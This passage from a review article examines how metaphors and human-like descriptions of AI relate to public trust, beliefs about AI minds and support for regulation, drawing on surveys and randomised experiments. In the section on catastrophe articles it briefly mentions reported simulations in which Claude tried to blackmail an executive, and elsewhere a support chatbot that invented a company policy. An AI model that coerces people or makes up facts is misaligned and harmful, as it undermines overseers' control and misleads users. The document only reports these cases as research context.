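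Older participants also trusted AI more, and "friend" was more common among those over 38. This is the least secure of the three findings, because people aged 65 or over are about a fifth of American adults but never made up more than 2.7% of a month's participants, even though Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative. Older people who do paid surveys online are also probably more comfortable with computers than others their age.

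*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 1,530 American adults aged up to 78, the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw a simulated chatbot as less human-like than older groups did. However, in a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 American citizens, 18% of those under 30 said they had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot, compared with 10% of all adults. A young person may consider a chatbot a friend and still compare AI to a search engine when asked how it works.

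### Which comes first

A metaphor may affect trust. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a professor may stop checking its answers, because professors usually know their subject. Cheng and colleagues seem to have this risk in mind when they warn designers about figurative language and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". They also state that their data can't show cause and effect.

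Trust may just as well come first, as when someone who already distrusts AI picks "thief" to say so. In some answers, the metaphor is hard to separate from the trust. One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", and a few minutes later had to rate their agreement with "I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate". The scores for warmth and competence are based on the whole sentence, including the part after "because", so some of the 9% may come from measuring one opinion twice. The order of the questions could add to this, since someone who has just called AI a thief may feel obliged to rate it low on trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but don't think it undermines their findings.

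Experience with AI may also affect both what people compare it to and how much they trust it. In May 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes. Their answers varied greatly with how often they used chatbots.

| Answer | Uses chatbots a few times a year | A few times a month or week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
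| AI is "just a tool" | 76% | 51% | 27% |
| AI has become somewhat like a friend or confidante | 11% | 10% | 29% |
| AI has the capacity to think and reason | 33% | 54% | 76% |
| AI cares about my well-being | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Trusts AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot | 11% | 38% | 66% |

The first column covers only about 80 people, so its figures could easily be off by ten points. Still, daily users were the most likely to describe AI as a friend and the most likely to trust it. Daily use might produce both attitudes without either causing the other. People who trust chatbots may also use them more, or lonely people may both trust them and use them more.

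Cheng and colleagues adjusted for AI use and found that it predicted trust more strongly than anything else they measured. But they measured it crudely, by asking which of eight tools people had heard of or used, on a list that counted Anthropic and its model Claude separately. Someone who had read about five chatbots could score higher than someone who talked to one for hours every evening. Adjusting for a badly measured factor removes only part of its influence, and the rest can look like an effect of the metaphor.

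Following the same people over time would show whether their metaphors changed before their trust did. Cheng and colleagues, who recruited samples month by month, recommend this as a next step. Randomised experiments, such as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), can test the first explanation directly.

### Tools, friends and minds

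More recent surveys mostly give people a list of answers instead of asking for a metaphor, and the results depend heavily on the list. When Rainie and Husser asked "How would you describe your relationship with AI?", 45% chose "just a tool I use like a search engine or calculator", 38% said it was mostly a tool but that they sometimes had friendly conversations with it, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When the same survey later asked "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University body that helped run it.

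The number of people who called AI a friend nearly doubled from the first question to the second because only the first made them choose between descriptions. Many users evidently accept both. In a written answer quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one respondent calls AI "just a tool" and then adds, "It is my companion but I wouldn't say 'friend.'"

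These figures describe only people who use AI socially, who made up 27% of the about 4,000 internet users the researchers screened. The 17% of them who call AI a friend or confidante are therefore fewer than 5% of American adults online.

Interviews help explain how someone can see a chatbot as both a machine and a friend. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, participants knew that they were using an information-processing system but felt as if they were chatting with a friend. The researchers call this picture an "artificial human". Some participants described the chatbot as objective and unbiased, so they may have trusted it partly because it wasn't a person. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues also found users of Replika (a companion app) and ChatGPT who denied that chatbots had "real" human qualities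 and struggled to reconcile their relationships with social norms.

People also distinguish between a system that thinks and one that feels. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster, Stone (2025) reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else in the study except robots. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) draw the same distinction in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* and add that the public and experts often disagree about whether these systems have experiences.

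The social users in Rainie and Husser's survey gave answers in the same order, with 60% agreeing that AI can think and reason but only 36% agreeing that it cares about their well-being. A survey that asks whether AI "has a mind" would mix these beliefs. We also can't infer much about blame from either belief, because in experiments, seeing a mind in a system is only weakly linked to holding it responsible.

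Some people think of a chatbot as a database or a script rather than a mind or a friend. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it was guessing which words should come next, 21% that it was following a script and 6% that a human was writing the reply. The database answer is somewhat reasonable, since many chatbots now search the web, but it doesn't explain how a chatbot could invent a login policy.

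Mishra suspects that this belief leads to unwarranted trust. That is plausible, but his figures don't compare trust between people who hold the belief and people who don't. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose guessing words, almost the same as in the whole sample, which suggests that experience doesn't correct the mistake.

The survey also tested whether people understood "hallucination", the metaphor that the Glasgow philosophers dislike. Only 51% knew it means that an AI system makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the system was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

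Robots and science fiction are the first association with AI for fewer people than critics of science fiction might expect. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Of these, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*.

### Trust, risk and the wish for regulation

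Most Americans say they don't trust AI very much. In an April 2025 survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 22% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 51% said only some of the time. In February 2026, 58% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all. Trust also depends on what people are trusting a system with. Among Rainie and Husser's social users, 47% trusted AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot, but only 31% had that much confidence that their conversations were private.

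A system that seems human can increase both trust and perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) examined people's views of AI systems that support decisions. People who saw the system as more human-like had more confidence in its abilities, and those with more confidence saw less risk. But among people with equal confidence in it, those who saw it as more human-like saw more risk. These opposite effects can offset each other, so a survey that measured only human-likeness and risk might find little connection and miss both. People who knew more about the subject saw more risk, and the link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among them. The analysis assumes that human-likeness comes first, but regression can't prove this.

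Perceived risk predicts support for regulation better than trust does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no significant difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more worried that regulation was insufficient. Their support for legal rules depended mostly on whether they thought current European policy went far enough.

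This may explain an apparent contradiction in American opinion. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a nationally representative survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In the same survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one. Yet 67% of adults in Pew's February survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). If people want rules because they think AI is dangerous, they can want them even from a government they don't trust.

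None of these surveys links a particular metaphor to a particular policy. Cheng and colleagues compared people's metaphors for AI with their trust in it and willingness to adopt it, but not with their views on regulation. The surveys on regulation covered risk, trust and knowledge, but not what people compare AI to.

We can't fill the gap by combining the two sets of results. Suppose calling AI a thief correlates at 0.3 with distrust, and distrust correlates at 0.3 with support for strict rules. The correlation between using the metaphor and supporting strict rules could still be anything from −0.82 to 1, because the distrustful people who call AI a thief may not be the distrustful people who support strict rules.

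The metaphors are also too broad to show which policy a person would favor. Some participants in the "thief" group compared AI to tracing over another person's art, which is a complaint about copyright. Others wrote only that it was taking people's jobs, which might call for retraining or unemployment pay. Researchers could learn more by asking people for a metaphor and their reason for it, then asking the same people some weeks later to choose between specific measures, such as payment for artists, support for displaced workers and safety tests before release.

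## Experiments on how descriptions change beliefs and trust

In a typical experiment on metaphors, people are randomly split into two groups that read the same text with a different metaphor in it. Such experiments follow the design of *Metaphors We Think With*, in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked people how a fictional city, Addison, should deal with rising crime. Some read a report that described crime as a beast, and others read one that described it as a virus.

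### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach residents how to avoid it. If people carry these ideas over to crime, they should favour police and prisons when it is called a beast, and better schools and less poverty when it is called a virus.

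In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph that described crime in the city of Addison as either a wild beast "preying on" the city or a virus "infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what the city should do, and two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers after "beast" and 56% after "virus". Four online experiments varied where the metaphor appeared and what readers had to do.

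| Experiment | Where the word appeared | Readers' task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several phrases in the report | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | First sentence only | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Before the report, in a request for a synonym | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | First sentence only | Choose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
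| 5 | Last sentence only | Choose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The synonym experiment makes it unlikely that the word "beast" merely made readers think of hunting. The last experiment suggests that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret the sentences after it. For instance, the report included a statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could describe an animal attack or an infection. When the metaphor came at the end, readers had already interpreted that sentence without it.

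When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked the students to underline the most influential part of the report, only 3% underlined the metaphor, and most chose the crime statistics. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor affected even readers who couldn't remember it.

A common measure of the size of such an effect is

w = √(χ² / N),

where N is the number of answers and χ² measures how far they depart from what we would expect if the metaphor made no difference. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. In the first experiment, *w* was about 0.18. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also compared the effect with party politics. Across the online experiments, 48% of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement, against 40% of other people's, so one word seemed to make more difference than party did.

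### Failed replications and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tested the same metaphors in four new experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and texts without phrases like "defense systems have weakened", in case those phrases had caused the original result.

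The first three experiments had about 250 people each, so each had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. Readers ranked five policies, and 53% of those who had read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

Reading about crime did seem to increase Americans' preference for enforcement, whichever version of the text they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, it rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards. But a change in the questions may explain some of this rise, because people ranked policies for the country's top ten cities before reading and for Addison afterwards.

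Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), arguing that one of the five policies was now in the wrong category. Both teams had counted this policy, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined data from the largest failed replication with a new experiment. The effect reappeared but was much smaller, with 34.0% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus".

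This reanalysis is not very convincing, because its result depends on how a single option is classified. Under the old classification, the same combined data showed the opposite effect, and the 2011 rating of that option came from only 35 people. Contrary to the prediction, readers of "beast" were also somewhat more likely than readers of "virus" to choose welfare programmes and jobs (24% against 18%).

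Another new experiment in the reply is better evidence because it left out the disputed option. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and education reform. After the "beast" metaphor, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% after "virus". This is an effect size (*w*) of 0.09, about half the original figure. Patrols were the choice of 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats, so party made about three times as much difference as the metaphor.

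The metaphor probably affects opinions about crime, but by a few percentage points rather than eighteen. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors might matter more for other subjects, because readers may rely on them only when they need them to understand the text, and most people already have a clear idea of crime. Far fewer know how a language model works, so descriptions of AI might have a larger effect.

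### Human-like product descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether people trust an AI product more when its description makes it sound human. One of the four researchers, Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of such language, so any bias the team had would probably have been towards finding an effect.

Researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two recommender systems or two online health services, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. The human-like descriptions presented the product as a thinker that "knows" or "decides", an agent that "monitors" or "chooses", something biological with "neurons", or a speaker that "tells" users things. Each of the 954 participants, most of them from South Africa and the UK, saw one product of each pair in human-like wording and the other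 in plain wording. Depending on their group, participants were asked which product they would personally trust more, which would give its users better output, or both questions.

Overall, people did not choose the product with human-like wording more than half the time, as they would have if that wording increased trust. They made more than 7,000 comparisons, so a general preference of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up. The combination of product type and kind of wording seemed to matter more than whether the wording was human-like. Age was the only personal characteristic associated with a preference for either style.

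Participants could also explain their choices, and whichever description they had seen, they wrote about how much was at stake, wanting a human to do the job, and picking the lesser of two evils. To someone deciding whether to let an app diagnose her rash, such concerns matter more than whether the app is said to "know" or "process" her symptoms.

A forced choice shows which of two products a person trusts more, but she may trust neither, as the "lesser of two evils" answers suggest. The experiment therefore can't show whether years of human-like advertising have raised or lowered people's trust in AI products generally.

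### Machine, tool or companion

Allison Chen and colleagues used a stronger treatment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

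The videos differed in only one part. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video described what tasks models are good for, and the companion video presented models as possible social partners with intentions. The researchers based the three versions on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complicated thing. For example, we can explain a chess computer by its circuits, by what its program is for, or by saying that it wants to protect its queen.

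Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 among those who had seen the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference appeared in cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and in emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not in bodily ones such as feeling tired. It remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

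A difference of 0.36 is only 6% of the length of the scale. People who had seen the companion video still rated models very low on emotion. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings below those of people who had watched nothing. Many participants may already have thought of language models as tools, which was one of the most common comparisons in Cheng and colleagues' survey.

Trust in models' outputs averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. This result is more surprising, because critics often warn that people will trust a system too much if they think it has a mind. It makes sense, though, because hearing about the tasks a model does well gives people more reason to expect good answers than hearing that it might be pleasant company. Chen and colleagues asked only about trust in outputs, so they didn't test whether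 people who think of a chatbot as a companion might be readier to tell it about private matters, such as a divorce.

The tool video may also carry a risk. People who had seen it were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39) than people who had seen no video (4.70), although they had had no practice. Calling a system a tool is often recommended to keep expectations modest, but the tool video seems to have raised some expectations in this experiment.

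### Trusting a system and following its answers

People who say they trust a system may not act on its answers, so Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 new participants in August 2025. After watching a video or no video, participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. They could see a reply from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, when the question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, a contradictory reply began with yes but later mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

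Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. This figure ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups, so the videos made no significant difference to it. They did affect how people responded to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when its replies were consistent to 62% when they were contradictory. In the group that saw the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%.

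This caution is useful because these viewers kept accepting consistent replies about as often as others did and became warier only where there was a visible reason. However, false answers are often consistent. Participants as a whole agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, because the questions were too obscure for them to spot the errors. The email in which Sam invented a login policy for Cursor was also consistent, so thinking of Sam as a machine might not have helped the customers who received it.

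The second study also confirmed that the companion video makes people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but using a model seemed to weaken the effect. Among people who had seen that video, those who rated systems like Theta after working through the questions gave cognitive capacities an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. There was a similar drop among people who had seen the tool video. Half of Theta's replies contradicted themselves, so people may have been reacting to an unusually bad model, and using a good one could have the opposite effect.

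### The same articles in two vocabularies

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues edited excerpts from explanatory articles, news features and company publications, each into a human-like and a plain version, trying to change the wording but not the content. Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. In a passage about how nobody fully understands language models, the human-like version refers to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain version to "the mechanisms behind them".

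Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages of this material and passed a test on it. Before and after reading, they answered questions about whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether people could lose control of it, whether safety testing works, whether AI is good for society and who is responsible when it causes harm. The researchers derived 13 outcome measures from the answers.

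They compared changes in opinion rather than final opinions, because the groups differed from the start. Before reading anything, the two groups assigned to language models were already 0.36 points apart, on a five-point scale, in their views of AI's effect on society. The effect of the wording is therefore

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version).

On that question, both language-model groups became more positive by 0.13 points, so the effect was zero. For recommendation systems, the changes were 0.10 and 0.05 points, a difference of 0.05. The average effect for the two technologies was therefore about 0.025 points.

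An ordinary significance test can't tell us whether such a small figure means that wording has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect).

For views of AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was 8.2, meaning the results were about eight times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some. The odds that the wording made no difference also depend on what we believed beforehand. Someone who had thought it four times as likely that the wording made a difference as that it didn't should now think it about twice as likely that it didn't, since 8.2 divided by 4 is roughly 2.

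Hou and colleagues count a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. When they combined the data for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence for 12 of the 13 outcomes that the wording had no effect. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. For questions on a five-point scale, they assumed that any effect would typically be about half a point. If the true effect were a twentieth of a point, the calculation would usually still have favoured no effect. The results for language models alone are less clear, with only seven of the 13 outcomes above 3. When Hou and colleagues repeated that analysis assuming effects half as large, only two remained above 3. The study is good evidence that human-like wording doesn't have a large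 immediate effect on these opinions, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a few percentage points, the size found in the later crime experiments.

### Articles about catastrophe

The study may have found no effect because nothing people read in a single session would change their answers. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts that warned of catastrophe. These came from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

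These readers' view of AI's effect on society became more negative by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The questionnaire could therefore detect a shift in opinion after one session, so the absence of a shift in the wording experiment is more informative.

Readers of the catastrophe articles ended up more worried about losing control of AI than readers of neutral articles, even though their agreement with statements about loss of control fell slightly, by 0.14 points. In the four groups that read neutral articles, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The statements used after the reading were different from those used before it and made stronger claims, for instance that people may become unable to turn advanced systems off. The effect on confidence in safety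 testing is also larger when measured against the neutral groups than when measured as a before-and-after change. It comes to about half a point, because that confidence rose among people who read the neutral articles.

### Changing the words and changing the content

Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to the substance of a text than to human-like language. That is likely, but their catastrophe articles don't test it directly, because they differed from the neutral ones in subject, tone and argument and also contained human-like language. A stricter test would present a warning and a reassuring article, each with and without human-like language, so that researchers could measure the effects of wording and content separately.

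The distinction does help explain why Chen and colleagues found an effect where Hou and colleagues found almost none. The companion video presented models as having intentions, so a viewer who then rated them higher on intentions had accepted what the video told her. Hou and colleagues' readers received the same information in either version. Even the plain articles on language models included the claim that one model's answers on difficult tests were comparable to those of PhD students. A reader who remembers that comparison may not care much whether an article says the model "thinks" or "processes".

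In practice, it is hard to change a description's wording without changing its content. In one of the human-like passages, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, while the plain version also mentions the companies that use the systems to influence buyers. Metaphors can also contain claims. For example, "went rogue" implies that a chatbot disobeyed its instructions, but "the model is thinking" may convey very little to people who have said the same about slow computers for decades.

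This suggests that a metaphor influences readers more when they take it as information about the subject than when they take it as a figure of speech. "Beast" and "virus" fall in between, since neither is literally true but each hints at a different cause of crime. None of the experiments measured how literally readers took the words, although researchers could ask them.

### The strength of the treatment and the choice of question

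The studies may disagree partly because some of the materials made their point more openly than others. The companion video was about what kind of thing a language model is. In Hou and colleagues' edited articles, the human-like phrases were scattered through explanations of other matters, and a reader concentrating on how a model learns could easily have missed them. Length can't explain the disagreement, because the video had a clear overall effect in less than five minutes, while neither Inie and colleagues' descriptions of under 80 words nor Hou and colleagues' articles of several pages did.

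The studies also measured different beliefs, since Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, the subject of the companion video, while Hou and colleagues asked about doctors, teachers, safety tests and society. A reader who believes "the model decides" must also believe that it decides well, that medicine consists largely of such decisions, and that hospitals will solve the practical problems before concluding that "AI will be as good as my doctor". A small change in the initial belief may therefore make no measurable difference to that conclusion.

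Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The companion video clearly changed beliefs about models' minds, but no video clearly changed how often people followed Theta's answers overall. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about mental capacities, so their human-like articles could have changed those beliefs without affecting any of the 13 outcomes. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but they count against the assumption that people's trust, behaviour and political opinions will change to match once a description has changed what they think a system is.

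### One reading and years of exposure

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single reading or viewing. Freire and colleagues argue that descriptions of AI systems influence both how people understand them and what roles society allows them to have. Such an influence could build up over years, in which case these experiments could miss it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiment on choosing an issue to investigate suggests one way this could happen. Someone who has read that crime is a beast may look up police numbers rather than school budgets, find reasons to hire more police, and become surer of an opinion that the metaphor prompted.

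A small effect could also matter if it reached many people. If human-like wording changed the mind of one reader in a hundred, Hou and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it, but among 50 million readers it would change half a million minds.

On the other hand, people who read about AI for years also use it, and their own experience may affect their beliefs more than other people's descriptions do. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% had already used a chatbot. Ratings dropped among people who had just worked with Theta, which suggests that even a few minutes of use can offset part of a video's effect. Ordinary news coverage is also a weaker treatment than the companion video, because it rarely credits language models with mental abilities.

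Chatbots' own language may influence people's beliefs about them more than anything journalists write. People who talk to a chatbot regularly are directly exposed to the ELIZA effect, the impression that fluent text has a mind behind it. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" in news articles is unlikely to remove that impression.

A longer experiment could test whether the effects build up. For six months, a news app could show all its readers the same AI stories, with plain wording for half of them and wording that describes AI as human-like for the other half, and ask both groups about AI every few weeks. Both groups would still hear human-like descriptions from friends, advertisements and chatbots, so the experiment would measure only the effect of adding a little more of this language. The effect might be larger on people who had never heard it, but they would be difficult to find.

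## Experiments on support for regulation and on which risks people attend to

Few experiments on policy views vary the metaphor used for AI. Most give people different news about it, which is more like the catastrophe articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* than its human-like wording. Those articles changed some of readers' opinions, while the wording hardly changed them. The news experiments still give a rough upper limit on a metaphor's effect, because a metaphor that adds no information will probably change policy views less than news does.

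### Echoes and amplifiers

The main exception is the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute is a non-profit in Washington that advises campaigners on wording. It wanted to help people see how AI can reproduce racial and economic bias.

In December 2022, its researchers tried seven metaphors in short interviews with 50 people. Three of them (an amplifier, a telescope and steroids) present AI as enlarging an existing bias. Three more compare AI's predictions to guessing the plot of a film, giving someone a credit score and rigging a game. The last compares AI to a saw that cuts further and further off course if someone sets it up wrongly.

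The larger tests were three online surveys of American adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 participants in total. Each participant read one of 32 short messages or, in the control groups, nothing. About a dozen of the messages used a metaphor, such as an echo, data mining, shredded paper taped back together, or the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

The amplification metaphor lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% compared with the control group. The echo metaphor made no clear difference by itself, but when the message also explained that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 6.5%. "Garbage in, garbage out" raised agreement with similar statements by up to about 7%. Plain explanations had similar effects. For example, describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret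 the results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%.

These results provide little evidence about the effects of the metaphors themselves. The control group read nothing, whereas the echo message contained a definition of AI and a statement that its biases cause real harm, as well as the metaphor. Its readers may have agreed that biased AI causes harm just because they had read that statement. The third survey allows a better test, because one echo message and one amplification message are almost identical apart from the metaphor. But the FrameWorks Institute's published charts compare messages only with the control group.

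The number of tests is also a problem. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, there were roughly 160 possible comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant even if no message had any effect.

All three surveys also asked about policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, or making companies get permission before they train AI on personal data. None of the published charts shows an effect of a metaphor on these answers. In the interviews, people who had heard the amplifier comparison suggested more government regulation, but also better training for programmers and media literacy lessons for users. The metaphor evidently helped them see a problem but did not lead them to a single remedy.

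### Good and bad news about AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied only the news people read about AI, assigning 2,142 Americans to one of four short texts or none. Readers of the favourable texts learned that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more in combination with other policies. Readers of the unfavourable texts learned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Half of the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

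A similar experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. Roughly 1,700 Americans read about either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Neither experiment tested a metaphor.

The table gives each change, relative to the control group, as a percentage of the length of the scale.

| What people read | Change in how good they thought AI's effects would be | Change in support for regulation |
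|---|---|---|
| Favourable text on energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10.3% | −2.1% |
| Unfavourable text on energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | −14.7% | +2.7% |
| Article on benefits (May 2024) | +6.7% | No clear change |
| Article on risks (May 2024) | −13.3% | +3.5% |

Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of favourable messages, but the 2.1% fall is uncertain. It was only 4.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, with a one-sided p-value of 0.069. If the texts had no effect, chance would still produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. Among readers of the unfavourable texts, support rose by 5.4 points (p = 0.027). The gap of nearly 10 points between the two groups of readers is better evidence that such news affects support than either group's difference from the control group.

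In both experiments, support for regulation changed at most about a quarter as much as the belief the text addressed. This is not very surprising, since someone who learns that AI saves energy in buildings may still want limits on data centres. The effect was larger when the policy was closer to the subject of the text. The favourable texts, which were about buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points.

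After reading the article on risks, people also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Readers of the unfavourable energy texts became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though these texts covered only electricity and emissions. People seem to apply bad news about one aspect of AI to AI as a whole. This suggests that a vivid metaphor for one danger could also affect their overall view of AI, but neither experiment tested that.

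An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), compared a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame in a survey of 1,936 American adults. People in the second group read only a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The experiment didn't test a metaphor, because "Pandora's box" was the researchers' name for the frame and didn't appear in the text people read.

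The researchers combined answers on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support for AI. People who had read a sentence on dangers averaged 2.41, and those who had read one on progress averaged 2.59. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who had read neither sentence. People who had read both averaged 2.55. Most people hear both sides in ordinary life, so experiments with one-sided messages may overstate the effect of news coverage.

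The pictures in this experiment were closer to metaphors than the sentences were, because placing a picture next to the definition of AI invites a comparison. Some participants saw a Terminator robot and other menacing AIs from films, while others saw Siri and Alexa, friendly-looking robots or no picture. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the menacing film AIs with the sentence on dangers, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the sentence on progress. These are the extremes of 16 groups, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, the pattern resembles the results of the first crime experiments, in which a metaphor seemed to work only when it affected how people understood the text that came with it.

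### Particular dangers and particular rules

In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias also varied the risk rather than a metaphor, assigning 1,310 people in the EU and the US to read about disinformation, job losses or online child safety. Disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than those of liberals, who supported it more strongly overall. A metaphor might likewise affect only people who don't yet have a firm opinion, and an average across all participants could hide that effect.

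In December 2025 Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg varied the content of proposed AI regulations. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features vary at random in this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

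People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety, but left-right ideology made no difference.

Before choosing, all participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks at work, in policing or in war, so the experiment can't show whether a one-sided account or a metaphor would change their preferences. But it does suggest that researchers could learn more by testing whether metaphors change the kind of regulation people prefer. When most people already want regulation, a metaphor that makes them want slightly more of it won't change much. One that made them prefer government inspections to company self-regulation could matter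 more, because opinion on that choice is more evenly divided.

### Stories for state legislators

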